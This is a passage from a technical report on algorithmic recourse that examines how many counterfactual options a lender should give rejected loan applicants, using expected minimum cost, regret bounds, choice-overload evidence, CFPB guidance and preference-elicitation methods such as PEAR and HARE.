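Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, study such shared sets. They assume that the lender shows each person one option from the set and that she acts on it only if the benefit outweighs the effort. They aim to maximise the lender's profit, so of the options she would accept, the lender shows her the one that most improves her chance of repaying, even if an easier one would also get her the loan. They argue that the extra improvement is likely to be good for her in the long run, which may be true, but she has not agreed to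 it.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez use set cover to prove that finding the best shared set is NP-hard. They also show that profit has diminishing returns, so greedy selection has the same 1 − 1/e guarantee. They compare their method with two that are closer to this report's measures. One minimises the average cost of each person's nearest option, which they treat as a k-median problem, and the other maximises the number of people with an option they would accept. As expected, their method earns the lender more, since it is the only one that optimises profit.

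A shared set can neglect small groups. In an experiment on credit-card data with a set of 32 options, greedy selection favoured people aged 25 to 59 and offered nothing to those over 60. People can't change their age group, so options designed for younger people were no use to older ones. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez fixed this by giving each age group a quota of options, which spread the improvement more evenly across groups. With quotas, the guarantee for greedy selection falls to one half, which seems an acceptable reduction.

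In these experiments every person has the same cost function, based on the largest percentile shift, so the columns differ only because people have different records. A lender that is also unsure about applicants' preferences could give each person several columns, one for each sampled cost function. With 500 applicants and 20 cost functions each, the matrix would have 10,000 columns.

*COMRECGC* (2025) addresses models that classify graphs, meaning networks of linked items. It looks for a small set of changes that many inputs have in common, chosen to cover as many inputs as possible. In lending, people would share a change, such as "reduce your debt by $2,000", instead of the record they should end up with. A shared change is probably easier to publish as general advice, but the lender has to check that it is valid for each person.

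### How many cost functions to sample

When the columns are a random sample, the set with the lowest EMC in the matrix may not be the best under the full cost distribution, because with thousands or billions of sets to choose from, some will have a low EMC in the sample by chance.

A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits this error when all costs lie between 0 and 1. For a single set chosen in advance, the probability that its EMC in a sample of M cost functions is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2Mε²). A pool of N options contains fewer than Nᵏ sets of k, so the probability that any of them is off by more than ε is at most Nᵏ times as large. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

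ε = √( (k ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2M )

With 500 options, sets of five, 1,000 samples and δ at .05, ε is about .13. The lender can be 95% confident that every set's true EMC is within .13 of the figure in its matrix. The set it picks could be up to .26 worse than the best, because the matrix could underestimate the chosen set's EMC by .13 and overestimate the best set's by .13. Halving ε takes four times as many samples. If costs can go up to 3, as they can for options that change three features, ε is three times as large.

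The formula requires far more samples than Yadav and colleagues found necessary. In their test, about 20 samples satisfied nearly as many users as 1,000, but with 20 samples the formula gives an ε of .93, which is almost the whole range. The formula covers the worst case and treats every set as a separate chance to be wrong, although many sets share most of their options and have similar errors. Yadav and colleagues' test was also undemanding, because it had only 100 users and used the same lenient measure of satisfaction as the main experiments. Twenty samples may be enough to avoid the features that users refuse to change, but too few to tell an EMC of .25 from one of .30.

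De Mathelin and colleagues provide some evidence from clustering. To choose k items from n, their method evaluates swaps on a random sample of 100 log(kn) columns, which would be about 780 columns for choosing five options from 500. On the smaller datasets they tested, the best version came within 1.7% of a full search in about 15% of the time. They also warn that the sample may miss a small group of unusual items, and the chosen set may then not serve that group. The same can happen to applicants. If 2% of people with this record have an unusual constraint, a sample of 20 people will miss all of them about two times in three, while a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include some.

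Drawing more samples requires no runs of the model, so there is little reason to stop at 20. The lender should also score its final set on a fresh sample, since the score from the original matrix is likely to be too good. For one set and 1,000 new cost functions, the formula without the k ln N term gives a margin of about 0.04.

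## How many options to offer

An extra option never raises anybody's minimum cost, because an applicant can ignore it. If the lender judged lists by EMC or coverage alone, no list would score better than the longest possible one. The lender therefore has to weigh the gain from each extra option against the effort of reading it, the risk of a wrong choice and the information it reveals about the model. The gain is the easiest of these to measure.

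### Reading the curve

The lender can find the best set of each size and plot its score. These are the results for the loan example:

| Number of options | Set with the lowest EMC | EMC | Highest coverage at .3 | Lowest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | .533 | 33% | .4 |
| 2 | A and B | .383 | 67% | .4 |
| 3 | A, B and C | .217 | 83% | 0 |
| 4 | A, B, C and D | .217 | 83% | 0 |

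The figures in a row can come from different sets. In the first row, the EMC comes from offering D, which has the lowest EMC of any single option but covers nobody at .3. The 33% comes from offering either A or B alone.

Both EMC and coverage stop improving at three options. Applicant 6 is still uncovered, since her easiest option is C, at .5. A longer list from the same pool can't help her, so the lender would have to find a new kind of option or change the terms of the loan. The lender can detect this limit before choosing a set by scoring the whole pool, which gives the lowest EMC and highest coverage that any set from it can reach. If the whole pool scores badly, the lender should improve the pool rather than offer more options from it.

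The number of options needed also depends on how much effort people will accept. At a threshold of .55, D alone covers 67% of applicants, and at .65 it covers everybody. A lender can therefore offer fewer options if it expects applicants to accept moderately hard changes.

A later option can help more than an earlier one. The second option lowers the EMC by .150 and the third by .167. This is consistent with diminishing returns, which apply when the lender keeps the existing options and adds to them, whereas here D drops out when the list grows from one option to two. The second option doesn't reduce worst-case regret at all and the third eliminates it, so a lender that stopped when an added option brought little improvement could miss a larger gain from the next one.

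A curve drawn from greedy selection looks smoother but can mislead in another way. Because the greedy method starts with D, its EMC is .533, .417, .300 and .217 for one to four options, and adding the fourth seems to lower EMC by .083. The lender can remove this false gain by using swaps to improve the set at every size.

As with a single set, the lender should score the whole curve on newly sampled cost functions, because longer lists can fit the original sample more closely.

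### Options that change fewer features

How quickly coverage rises depends heavily on how many features each option changes. Suppose that applicants are willing to change any given feature with probability one half, independently of the others. An option that changes s features is then usable with probability (1/2)ˢ. If j options all change separate features, the share of applicants with at least one usable option is

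share reached = 1 − (1 − (1/2)ˢ)ʲ

| Features changed by each option | 1 option | 2 options | 3 options | 5 options | 10 options | Options needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 97% | 99.9% | 4 |
| Two | 25% | 44% | 58% | 76% | 94% | 9 |
| Three | 12.5% | 23% | 33% | 49% | 74% | 18 |

In the loan example, A, B and C each change one feature and D changes all three. If applicants refused features in this way, D would be usable for 12.5% of them, and at least one of A, B and C would be usable for 87.5%. Adding D to the other three would not help any more applicants, because anyone who can make small changes to all three features can also change any one of them, though she may find the larger change harder.

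The table overstates how many applicants long lists reach, because there are soon no separate features left to change. Eighteen options that each change three separate features would require a form with 54 features. When options overlap, they reach fewer people. Two options that each change two separate features reach 44% of applicants, but if they have one feature in common, they reach only 37.5%. If every option includes the same feature, no list can reach more than half of applicants. The LendingClub borrower described earlier had this problem, since all four of his options required a better loan grade.

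Refusals can also be correlated. Applicants with no free time will refuse every option that takes time, so offering more such options doesn't help them.

### The test of set sizes

Yadav and colleagues tested set sizes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 on 100 people from the census data, with the usual 5,000 model runs and 1,000 sampled cost functions. The share of satisfied users kept rising up to 30 options, but Yadav and colleagues concluded that 3 to 10 were usually enough to come close to the maximum. Even with one to three options, their method satisfied many more users than any rival method. Random search did not improve with larger sets, because the space of possible records is so large that extra random options rarely suit anyone.

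This range is about what the arithmetic predicts. Three options that each change one feature should give 87.5% of users a usable option, and ten that each change two should give 94% one. In the main experiment on the same data, the average option changed just under three of the 12 features. The formula predicts that ten options that each change three features would suit 74% of users, and the method's options suited 76%. The close match is partly luck, since the options must have overlapped, but it supports the view that refused features explain most of the curve.

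One weakness of the test as a guide to list length is that every set size had the same budget of model runs. COLS uses one run for each option in every round, so it had about 5,000 rounds to improve a single option but only about 167 to improve a set of 30. The larger sets were probably further from the best possible, so the true curve may rise for longer than the measured one.

Second, the simulated users read every option without effort and always chose the one that was easiest for them to carry out. Yadav and colleagues stopped at 30 options because people would find it hard to evaluate more, but the simulation did not include that difficulty. The experiment therefore shows how much extra options can help, but not how much harder they make the choice.

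### Letting the data choose the number

The lender can offer different numbers of options to different people. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, choose the number separately for each person. Their method learns what records with a favourable outcome look like, then gives more weight to those close to the applicant's record that differ from it in few features. It draws 10,000 candidates, discards any that the model rejects or that break known causal rules, and sorts the rest into clusters. The applicant receives one option from each cluster, the most central one.

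The method chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which is high when options are much closer to others in their own cluster than to those in the nearest other cluster. Lists averaged 4.09 options on the census data, 3.49 on the German credit data and 2.67 on the Give Me Some Credit dataset.

Sabu and colleagues also counted how many different combinations of features each list changed, a useful check on any method. A rival method, LiCE, returned ten options per person, but on two of the datasets all ten changed the same combination, and on the third the average was 1.18 combinations. Ten options that all change the same features are no better than one for an applicant who refuses to change one of those features. The new method's lists were much shorter but more varied, averaging 2.52, 3.36 and 1.83 combinations.

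However, the number of clusters in the data can differ from the number of options applicants need. Moving to another region and starting a business would probably form its own cluster, even if nobody preferred it. Two options in one cluster might differ in the single feature that some applicants refuse to change. The silhouette score also requires at least two clusters, so a lender can't use it to decide that one option is enough. Clustering is a reasonable way to remove repetition, but a lender with a cost distribution should choose the number by how much each extra option lowers the EMC.

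### A complete list of minimal changes

A lender could try to avoid relying on the cost distribution by listing every minimal change, which is a valid change that would stop working if any part of it were smaller. If larger changes are never easier, each applicant's easiest option must be on this list, whatever her costs are.

Campbell and Moskovitch (2026) study a closely related list in *Local Stability of Rankings*. They ask how much an item's data would have to change for it to move more than a given number of positions in a ranking. In one of their examples, a fictional computer science department ranks first but would fall to third with four fewer publications on computer systems. They compare changes attribute by attribute, as the rule for removing dominated options does, so they need no cost function. Adding three publications on AI and two on systems is a larger change than adding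 two on AI alone, but if one change adds only three on AI and another adds only two on systems, neither is larger than the other.

The list can be enormous. For example, if a lending model approves anyone who improves any five of ten yes-or-no features, there are already 252 minimal changes. Campbell and Moskovitch prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the list for every ranking function, unless a widely held assumption about computational complexity is false.

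They approximate the list by trying random changes and keeping the smallest ones that move the item too far. To check the list, they draw new random changes from the region it marks as safe and measure what share still move the item too far. About 600 draws are enough to estimate an upper limit on that share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. A lender could check its pool the same way, by testing random changes smaller than any option it has found. If many of them lead to approval, the pool is missing easier options.

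### Guarantees for every applicant

Database researchers faced the same problem when they tried to show shoppers every product that someone might reasonably prefer, because the full list was often too long to be useful. Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues (2010), in *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases*, proposed showing k products chosen so that no shopper would lose more than a small share of the value she would get from her favorite product in the whole database. Each shopper values a product as a weighted sum of its scores on d criteria. Her weights are unknown, except that none is negative.

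One of their examples has five cars, described by fuel economy and horsepower. A buyer who weights fuel economy at .2 and horsepower at .8 values her best car at 165.4. If the dealer shows her only two cars, both with low horsepower, the better one is worth 117.4 to her. Her regret ratio is the share of value lost, (165.4 − 117.4)/165.4, or 29%.

Nanongkai and colleagues prove that some set of k products always keeps every shopper's regret ratio at or below

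(d − 1) / (t + d − 1), where t is (k − d + 1)^(1/(d−1)) rounded down

This limit doesn't depend on how many products there are. The method behind it first takes the best product on each of the first d − 1 criteria. It then cuts each of those criteria into t equal intervals, which divides the products into t^(d−1) boxes, and takes from each box the product that is best on the last criterion. Products in the same box are similar on the other criteria, so a shopper loses little by accepting the chosen one.

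The number of boxes grows very fast with the number of criteria. To guarantee a regret ratio of at most 10%, the formula requires 10 products for two criteria, 326 for three and 19,686 for four. Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets*, improved on this. They showed that for a regret ratio of ε, a set whose size is of the order of

1/ε^((d−1)/2)

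is enough, and that no better general bound is possible. Halving the permitted regret then roughly doubles the size of the set for three criteria, quadruples it for five and multiplies it by 32 for eleven.

On real databases, the regret ratio is usually much lower than in the worst case. In the experiments by Nanongkai and colleagues, ten products kept it within 1% for two criteria, and 20 products kept it within 16% for six. But a lender can't count on this in advance. *GRMR* (2020), which also allows negative weights, proves that finding the smallest set that meets a given limit is NP-hard for three or more criteria.

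These results apply only partly to recourse. If an applicant's effort is a weighted sum of the sizes of the changes, the lender can treat a smaller change in a feature as a higher score. The guarantee then limits the share she loses of her saving, which is the effort she avoids compared with an imaginary option that makes the largest possible change to every feature. It doesn't limit how many times more effort she has to make, so someone whose best option requires .01 units of effort might still get one that requires .10. The guarantee also fails for applicants who refuse to change a feature at all.

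The worst case is different, and easier to calculate, when applicants refuse outright to change some features. Suppose ten features can change and the model approves anyone who changes two of them, but for every pair, some applicants will change only those two. To suit all of them, the lender needs an option for each of the 45 pairs. If approval requires changing three features instead, the lender needs an option for each of the 120 sets of three.

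The list can be much shorter if it is judged by the share of applicants it suits. If applicants accept each feature with probability one half, the 45 options suit 98.9% of them, but five options that use non-overlapping pairs of features suit 76%. A letter with three or four options can therefore do well on average, but with ten features it generally can't include a suitable option for everyone.

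### Reading and choosing

Long lists take longer to read and may put people off choosing at all, an effect psychologists call choice overload. The evidence for this effect is mixed. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants in total. The average effect of offering more options was effectively zero, according to Research Live's *New frontiers*. The effect varied widely, and larger choices increased purchases in some settings and reduced them in others.

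In a later meta-analysis, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) did find a significant overall effect once they accounted for the conditions that make overload more likely. So overload seems to occur in some circumstances, but neither result gives a general number of options at which it begins.

Results about shopping don't transfer easily to loan refusals. Applicants have more reason than most shoppers to read carefully, but each option is also harder to judge because it may involve months of work. Chernev and colleagues found that four measures of overload work equally well: satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the choice, and switching to another option. For a lender, putting off the choice probably matters most, because an applicant who never acts gains nothing from the options. The lender could send randomly chosen applicants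 two, three or five options and compare how many in each group start on one.

Even without overload, extra options can do harm if people sometimes choose wrongly. Under the logistic model described earlier, with γ at 5, the expected cost in the loan example is .533 for D alone, .410 for A and B, and .263 for A, B and C. Adding D to those three raises it to .299. D is not the lowest-cost option for any applicant, but it looks acceptable enough that some choose it over a much easier one. The lender should therefore delete an option that leaves the EMC unchanged, because it can still lead applicants to choose badly.

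### The four-reasons guidance

*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the US federal rule about credit notices, doesn't require lenders to give any particular number of reasons for a refusal. But it states that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

That sentence was still in the commentary in August 2026, but Regulation B itself is changing. In June, Lee (2026) reported in *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings* that the bureau was preparing a revision. In October, two organisations sued over the bureau's decision to remove or narrow three of the regulation's protections, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. A lender should check the current text before relying on the guidance.

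The guidance is about reasons for refusal, not recourse options. A lender may write "length of residence" without explaining that the applicant's residence was too short. One method the CFPB accepts is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, whether or not she can change them. An option, by contrast, describes a complete set of changes that would lead to approval. It may address several reasons, some of which other options also address.

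The applicant also uses the two lists differently, since she needs all the main reasons to understand the decision but only one workable option to act on it. Four options is a sensible starting point, but the guidance provides no evidence that a fifth would be useless. The options don't replace the required reasons, so she has to read both.

### What each option reveals

The warning from Barocas and colleagues that outsiders could reconstruct a model is easy to make concrete when the model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a weight and approves anyone whose total reaches a cut-off. If an applicant falls short by g points, the smallest sufficient change to feature j alone is

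change needed = g / weight of feature j

Suppose the letter lists two options, earning $5,000 more or owing $2,000 less, and each is just enough to change the decision. She can then work out that a dollar of debt counts 2.5 times as much as a dollar of income. Each further option that changes one new feature reveals another relative weight. If the model has ten features and the letter includes a minimal option for each, she can work out the whole decision rule. A group of applicants could usually do the same by comparing letters with one option each, so a short list makes reconstructing a simple model slower but doesn't prevent it.

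More complicated models are harder to reconstruct, because each option shows only one place where the decision changes. The lender can also round the required changes up, for instance to a $6,000 increase in income. This reveals less about the model and gives the applicant a margin if the lender later retrains it, but she has to make a larger change. If rounding could protect the model, the lender should not use secrecy as an excuse to leave out an option that many applicants need.

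### When to stop

A simple rule is to add an option as long as it lowers the EMC by more than a stated amount, λ, which represents the cost of making every applicant's letter one option longer. Because the gains may not shrink steadily, it is safer to compare all sizes at once and choose the k that minimises

EMC of the best set of k options + λk

In the loan example, three options are best when λ is below about .158, and one option is best above that. Two options are never best, because the third lowers the EMC more than the second does. With λ at .155, a lender that considered one extra option at a time would reject the second, which lowers the EMC by only .150, and so would never consider the third. Offering all three lowers the EMC by .317, slightly more than the .310 that λ adds for the two extra options.

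The lender must choose λ by judgement, but a rough figure is often enough. It can ask how much easier another option would have to make the average applicant's best choice to justify adding a paragraph to everyone's letter. Here, any answer from just above 0 to .158 leads to the same three options. If the lender's estimate of expected cost already accounts for wrong choices, as in the logistic example, λ should cover only reading time and disclosure, so that the same harm isn't counted twice.

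A lender that judges sets by coverage can use the same rule with λ in percentage points. At a threshold of .3, the second option adds 33 points and the third adds 17. The lender should offer three options if it requires each extra one to cover at least another 10% of applicants, and two if it requires 20%.

For small values of λ, the lender needs a larger sample to tell whether a gain is real. A sample of 1,000 new cost functions gives a margin of about .04, which may be too wide, and reducing it to .01 takes about 18,000.

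The rule's one serious flaw is that it can neglect small groups. Suppose that 2% of applicants have an unusual constraint, and that one extra option would lower their cost from 1 to .2. This large improvement for them lowers the EMC by only .016, so a lender with λ at .05 would leave the option out, and the same people would always receive a letter that doesn't help them. Before settling on a length, the lender should check who remains uncovered and whether any option in the pool would suit them. If there are many small groups like this, the lender may do better to replace some of the options with a question about what the applicant can change.

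## Using the set to ask the user

When one letter can't include an option to suit every applicant, a lender can also use a short list of options to ask an applicant which she prefers. Her choice reveals something about how hard each change would be for her, and the lender can use that to decide what to show her next. A set of options used this way is called a choice question.

Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, for a single question, the lender doesn't have to choose between a set that contains something easy for the user and one that helps tell different users apart, even though the two aims seem to conflict.

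### What a pick reveals

Suppose the lender offers A and B, and every applicant picks the one that is easier for her. Applicants 1, 2, 5 and 6 pick A, and applicants 3 and 4 pick B. After each pick, the lender updates its cost distribution by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a cost function ∝ old probability × chance that a user with those costs makes this pick

A pick of A therefore rules out applicants 3 and 4 and leaves the other four equally likely. The average cost of each option changes accordingly:

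| Option | Before asking | After a pick of A | After a pick of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .617 | .500 | .850 |
| B | .650 | .900 | .150 |
| C | .700 | .600 | .900 |
| D | .533 | .550 | .500 |

Before the applicant answers, the best single recommendation is D, with an average cost of .533. After she picks between A and B, the best recommendation is the option she picked, with an average cost of .383. Her answer therefore lowers the average cost by .150. The average of .383 is also the EMC of A and B, because recommending the option she picked has the same result as letting her take it.

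A question is useful here only if the answer improves the advice. Telling applicants 1 and 2 apart would reduce the lender's uncertainty but wouldn't improve the advice, because A is easiest for both.

### Why the best list is also the best question

The table compares each pair's EMC with the average cost if the lender uses the pick to choose the best single recommendation:

| Pair shown | EMC (she takes her pick) | Average cost of the best recommendation after her pick |
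|---|---|---|
| A and B | .383 | .383 |
| A and C | .450 | .450 |
| A and D | .417 | .417 |
| B and C | .433 | .433 |
| B and D | .417 | .383 |
| C and D | .450 | .450 |

The two figures differ only for the pair B and D. Applicants 1, 2, 5 and 6 pick D, but A is easier for them on average (.5 against .55 for D), so the lender does better to recommend A. B and D therefore make as good a question as A and B, though a worse list, and no other pair makes a better question.

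Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem says that this always holds if people pick accurately: the best set of k options to recommend is also a best question with k options. In terms of cost, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take any question with k options. For each possible answer, find the best single recommendation, and collect these recommendations into a new set. For B and D, the new set is B and A.
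2. Offer the new set as a list. Each user could take the option that the lender would have recommended after her answer, but she can also take an easier one. The new set's EMC is therefore no higher than the average cost after asking the original question.
3. The best list has an EMC at least as low as the new set's.
4. Using the best list as a question can't do worse than its own EMC, because the lender can always recommend what the user picked. So the best list is at least as good a question as the one in step 1.

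The theorem makes finding the best question roughly 500 times faster with a pool of 500 options. To evaluate a question directly, the lender has to search the whole pool for the best recommendation after every possible answer, but calculating an EMC needs no such search. The same argument shows that the lender can build its questions entirely from valid options, since some set of them always makes at least as good a question as any set that includes hypothetical ones.

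The applicant can also stop after any question and act on her pick, or let the lender ask again. Applicants who picked B already have an average cost of .15, and no other option would be easier for them. Those who picked A can choose next between A and C. Applicants 1 and 2 keep A, applicants 5 and 6 switch to C, and the average over all six falls to .217. Showing two options at a time gives the same result as offering A, B and C together.

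The theorem covers only the next question. The best first question in a series of ten may be a different one, but Viappiani and Boutilier describe planning the whole series as impractical for all but trivial problems. In the loan example, the choice of first pair matters mainly for users who stop after one question. If everyone answers two, any of the six pairs can lead to .217 with a well-chosen second question.

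### The worst-case version

Viappiani and Boutilier proved a similar result for lenders that have a list of plausible cost functions but no probabilities. The lender judges a list by its worst-case regret, and a question by the highest regret that could remain after the user answers and the lender makes the safest recommendation. The list with the lowest worst-case regret is again a best question of the same size, and the two regrets are equal.

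However, the worst-case measure can make useful questions look worthless. Recommending D without asking anything has a worst-case regret of .4. If a user picks A over B, the safest recommendation is still D, with the same regret, and no other pair does better. By this measure, a lender considering only one question with two options has no reason to ask it. But if it asks about A and B anyway, and then shows A and C to those who picked A, every user reaches her easiest option and the regret falls to zero. A lender that relies on worst-case regret should therefore also consider questions with three options, or look two questions ahead.

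### Unreliable answers

If people sometimes pick the wrong option, an answer makes some cost functions less likely without ruling any out. Under the logistic model described earlier, with γ at 5, if the user picks A, the probabilities are about 30% for applicant 1, 29% for applicant 2, 19% each for applicants 5 and 6, and 2% for applicants 3 and 4 combined.

The theorem still holds under one kind of error, in which users pick each wrong option with the same small probability, however hard the choice is. The best list of at most k options is then still a best question with at most k options. The limit has to be "at most k" because an extra option can do harm when users make errors.

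With logistic errors, the best list may not be the best question, but it can't be much worse. Viappiani and Boutilier show that the loss is at most

W((k − 1)/e) / γ

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of x·eˣ. With γ at 5, the limit is about .056 for two options and .093 for three. The loss is limited because common mistakes are cheap and expensive ones are rare. For two options, the worst case is a cost difference of about .26, which people get wrong about 22% of the time. In the loan example there is no loss at all, because A and B remain both the best pair to offer and the best to ask about.

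### PEAR

De Toni et al. built these ideas into PEAR, short for Preference Elicitation for Algorithmic Recourse. Its options are plans, meaning ordered lists of steps such as finishing a qualification and then asking for a raise. PEAR starts from a distribution over the weights in a user's cost function and then repeats four steps:

1. It generates candidate plans with a search that favours a low expected cost, and builds a set of two to four by greedy selection.
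2. The user picks the plan she prefers.
3. It updates the distribution of weights by Bayes' rule, allowing for logistic errors. The exact calculation is intractable, so it draws random samples of weights instead.
4. It applies the first step of her chosen plan to a copy of her record and asks the next question from there. If that record would already be approved, it goes back to the original.

After a fixed number of questions, PEAR averages the updated weights and searches for the plan with the lowest cost under them.

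Step 4 lets PEAR learn how earlier steps change how hard later steps are for the user, for example whether a raise seems easier once the qualification is done. But it also weakens a benefit of the theorem, because the user can't always stop and carry out her latest pick as it stands. From the second question on, the plans may assume steps she hasn't taken.

De Toni et al. tested PEAR with simulated users on census and credit data. They rescaled regret so that 1 is the regret of the plan PEAR would recommend without asking anything, and 0 is that of the plan it would find if it knew the user's true weights. After ten questions, the best and worst results were:

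| Data | Four plans per question, accurate answers | Two plans per question, noisy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Census | .09 | .40 |
| Credit | .15 | .45 |

Even the worst result, a regret of .45, removes more than half of the avoidable cost. De Toni et al. say the plans cost at least 50% less than those that ignore preferences, but that doesn't follow from these figures. If the ideal plan costs half as much as the initial one, a regret of .45 means the final plan costs only about 28% less.

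PEAR's plans also had lower absolute costs than those of FARE, the search method it builds on. With noisy answers, PEAR's average costs were 147 on the census data and 100 on the credit data, compared with 286 and 162 for FARE using the average weights of the starting distribution. PEAR was less successful with people whom the model had scored especially low. On the credit data, it found a valid plan for only 58% of them, and learning someone's preferences doesn't help if the search can't find a valid plan.

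The simulated users were fairly easy to learn about because their weights came from the same kind of distribution that PEAR starts from. The main noisy tests also used the same error model that PEAR assumes. Real applicants could differ in both respects.

De Toni et al. object to methods that offer a ready-made pool of plans, because nothing guarantees that the pool contains a low-cost plan for this user. Every short list has this weakness, including PEAR's first question. That question is itself a recourse set, because PEAR chooses each question by the expected utility of selection, which is the EMC with the sign reversed. But PEAR can learn from the user's answer and generate new plans, whereas a letter offers plans only once. If the starting distribution gives a user's costs almost no probability, PEAR will still need many answers to correct it.

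The experiments don't show whether asking is better than offering a list. They compared PEAR only with methods that recommend a single plan, not with methods that choose a set, such as COLS. Answering ten questions with four plans each also means reading up to 40 plans, so a fairer test would give the same simulated users a well-chosen list of ten plans.

### Ruling out costs without probabilities

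The matrix method of Nguyen and colleagues, described earlier, also learns from comparisons, but it keeps a range of possible cost functions instead of a distribution. If the user prefers one option to another, the method discards every matrix that makes the preferred option the harder one.

In a simple example, two features have cost weights a₁ and a₂ of at most 1, and neither feature affects the other's cost. The user says they would rather change the second feature by 1.2 than the first by 1. Costs grow with the square of the change, so 1.44a₂ ≤ a₁. Since a₁ is at most 1, a₂ is at most about 0.69. This one answer lowers the worst-case cost of any change to the second feature alone by about 31%.

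This approach suits a lender with no evidence about how common different costs are, but wrong answers are a bigger problem than in PEAR. If every answer is taken strictly, one mistaken comparison can permanently exclude the user's true cost function. Viappiani and Boutilier call difficulty handling noisy answers the main limitation of regret-based methods. A lender could reduce this risk by repeating important comparisons, or by excluding a cost function only when several answers contradict it.

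### HARE

Kancheti's HARE (Human-in-the-loop Algorithmic Recourse) assumes no particular form of cost function. It starts with an option from any existing method and generates several others around it, in directions as different as possible. It then moves each one back towards the user's record until the model only just approves it, which removes unnecessary changes.

The user compares two candidates, then compares the preferred one with the next candidate, and so on until one remains. The next round generates new candidates around the remaining candidate. The default is 30 comparisons over five rounds, but the user can accept an option and stop after any round.

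If the user answers accurately, these comparisons always find the easiest candidate in a round. But more candidates require more comparisons, so HARE relies on later rounds to explore further. It also selects candidates by their direction in the data, so it shares the weakness of feature diversity described earlier.

Kancheti gave each simulated user an ideal record, chosen at random from those that the model would barely approve. The user judged candidates by comparing them with this ideal. On the census data, the starting options were an average distance of .93 from users' ideals. Ten comparisons in one round reduced this distance to .69, and 30 over five rounds reduced it to .58. Picking candidates at random increased the distance to 1.01, so the improvement came from the users' answers and not just from generating more options.

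These results show that HARE can move towards a target it isn't given, but they are weaker evidence of how much effort its suggestions would take in practice. One simulated user's ideal was to cut working hours from 35 a week to 2 while raising capital gains from 0 to about $17,000. HARE suggested 20.5 hours and about $12,500, which Kancheti calls more reasonable for this user. That suggestion is closer to the ideal, but few rejected applicants could make those changes.

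Kancheti also argues that comparing whole options is better than stating preferences about features in advance. In one example, a user with an income of 100 and a credit score of 20 says she would rather change her income. A system that used only this preference could tell her to reach an income of 150. When she sees the alternatives, she may prefer an income of 110 and a credit score of 25. This is a good argument against asking people to rank features when they don't know how much each would have to change, but it applies less to features they can't change at all.

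### Asking first what a person can change

A list of options can waste much of its space on features the user would have ruled out immediately. In the earlier example with ten features, where approval requires changing any two, a list of five options suited 76% of applicants and a list of 45 suited 98.9%. If the lender first asks each applicant which features she can change, it can reach the same 98.9% by sending each applicant one option.

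Budde and colleagues favour asking at this stage, because a system that starts with options may open with several that the person can't use. They distinguish hard constraints, which exclude a feature altogether, from soft constraints, which mark it as difficult. To test hard constraints, they simulated loan applicants who could change between one and four features, and compared an exhaustive search with a faster neural network:

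| Features the person can change | Exhaustive search: valid option found | Neural network: valid option found | Neural network: option plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

An option counts as plausible if the new record is at least as typical of the data as the person's current one. The exhaustive search accepts only plausible options, so it fails more often as constraints increase. The neural network usually still finds an option that the model approves, but that option is less often plausible. The researchers also chose at random which features each person could change, both for these simulated applicants and for real credit records. Compared with letting people change all four features, this lowered the neural network's validity from 99.9% to 96.3% for the simulated applicants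 and from 88.0% to 75.3% for the real records. Plausibility fell from 88.6% to 60.0% for the simulated applicants and from 95.6% to 88.6% for the real records.

These losses are not necessarily a reason to avoid asking. If someone can't change her income, advice to raise it never helped her, even though it counted as valid. By asking, the lender learns that she has no usable option and can then look for other changes or reconsider the terms of the loan. But asking can harm her if she marks a feature as impossible to change when it is only difficult, because the lender may then discard her best option. A careful lender would ask separately about what she can't change and what she would find hard to change, and let her revise her answers if no options are left.

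Soft constraints alone are not enough either. When simulated users ranked all four features by difficulty, the exhaustive search still found valid options for 95.9% of them. But between 39% and 49% of its recommendations included the feature the user found hardest, depending on how strongly the search penalised it. If an applicant can't change that feature, they can't use the recommendation. The neural network included the hardest feature in only 3% to 4% of cases, but its recommendations were much less plausible.

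Some evidence suggests that people also find hard constraints easier to give. In *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (2024), participants played a rejected loan applicant and adjusted their advice through an interface that showed up to three options at a time. They could set action constraints, which fix a feature or limit its range. They could also prioritize features with numerical weights, where a weight of 2 doubled the penalty for changing that feature. Participants preferred action constraints and found them less demanding, because they were easier to understand and gave more control. They also used the interface to explore other possibilities, but didn't always find every kind of constraint useful.

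This result supports asking what a person can't change before asking how hard everything else is to change. The priorities were numerical weights, not picks between options, so the result doesn't show that choice questions are demanding. Choice questions may be the better way to learn about difficulty because they don't ask for numerical weights.

### Offer, ask or alternate

In the loan example, several approaches lead to the same average cost but require different amounts of reading and correspondence:

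| Approach | Average cost | Different options read per person | People who need a second exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | .383 | 2 | None |
| A, B and C together | .217 | 3 | None |
| A and B, then A and C for those who picked A | .217 | 2.67 | 67% |
| A and B with "none of these", then C for those who chose it | .217 | 2.33 | 33% |

If a list of three or four options comes close to the EMC of the whole pool, the lender should send it. In this example, if the lender asks about A and B first, the average applicant reads a third of an option less, but two thirds of applicants have to write back and wait for another letter. Some may never reply. If 20% of those invited to compare A and C drop out and keep A, the average cost rises from .217 to .250.

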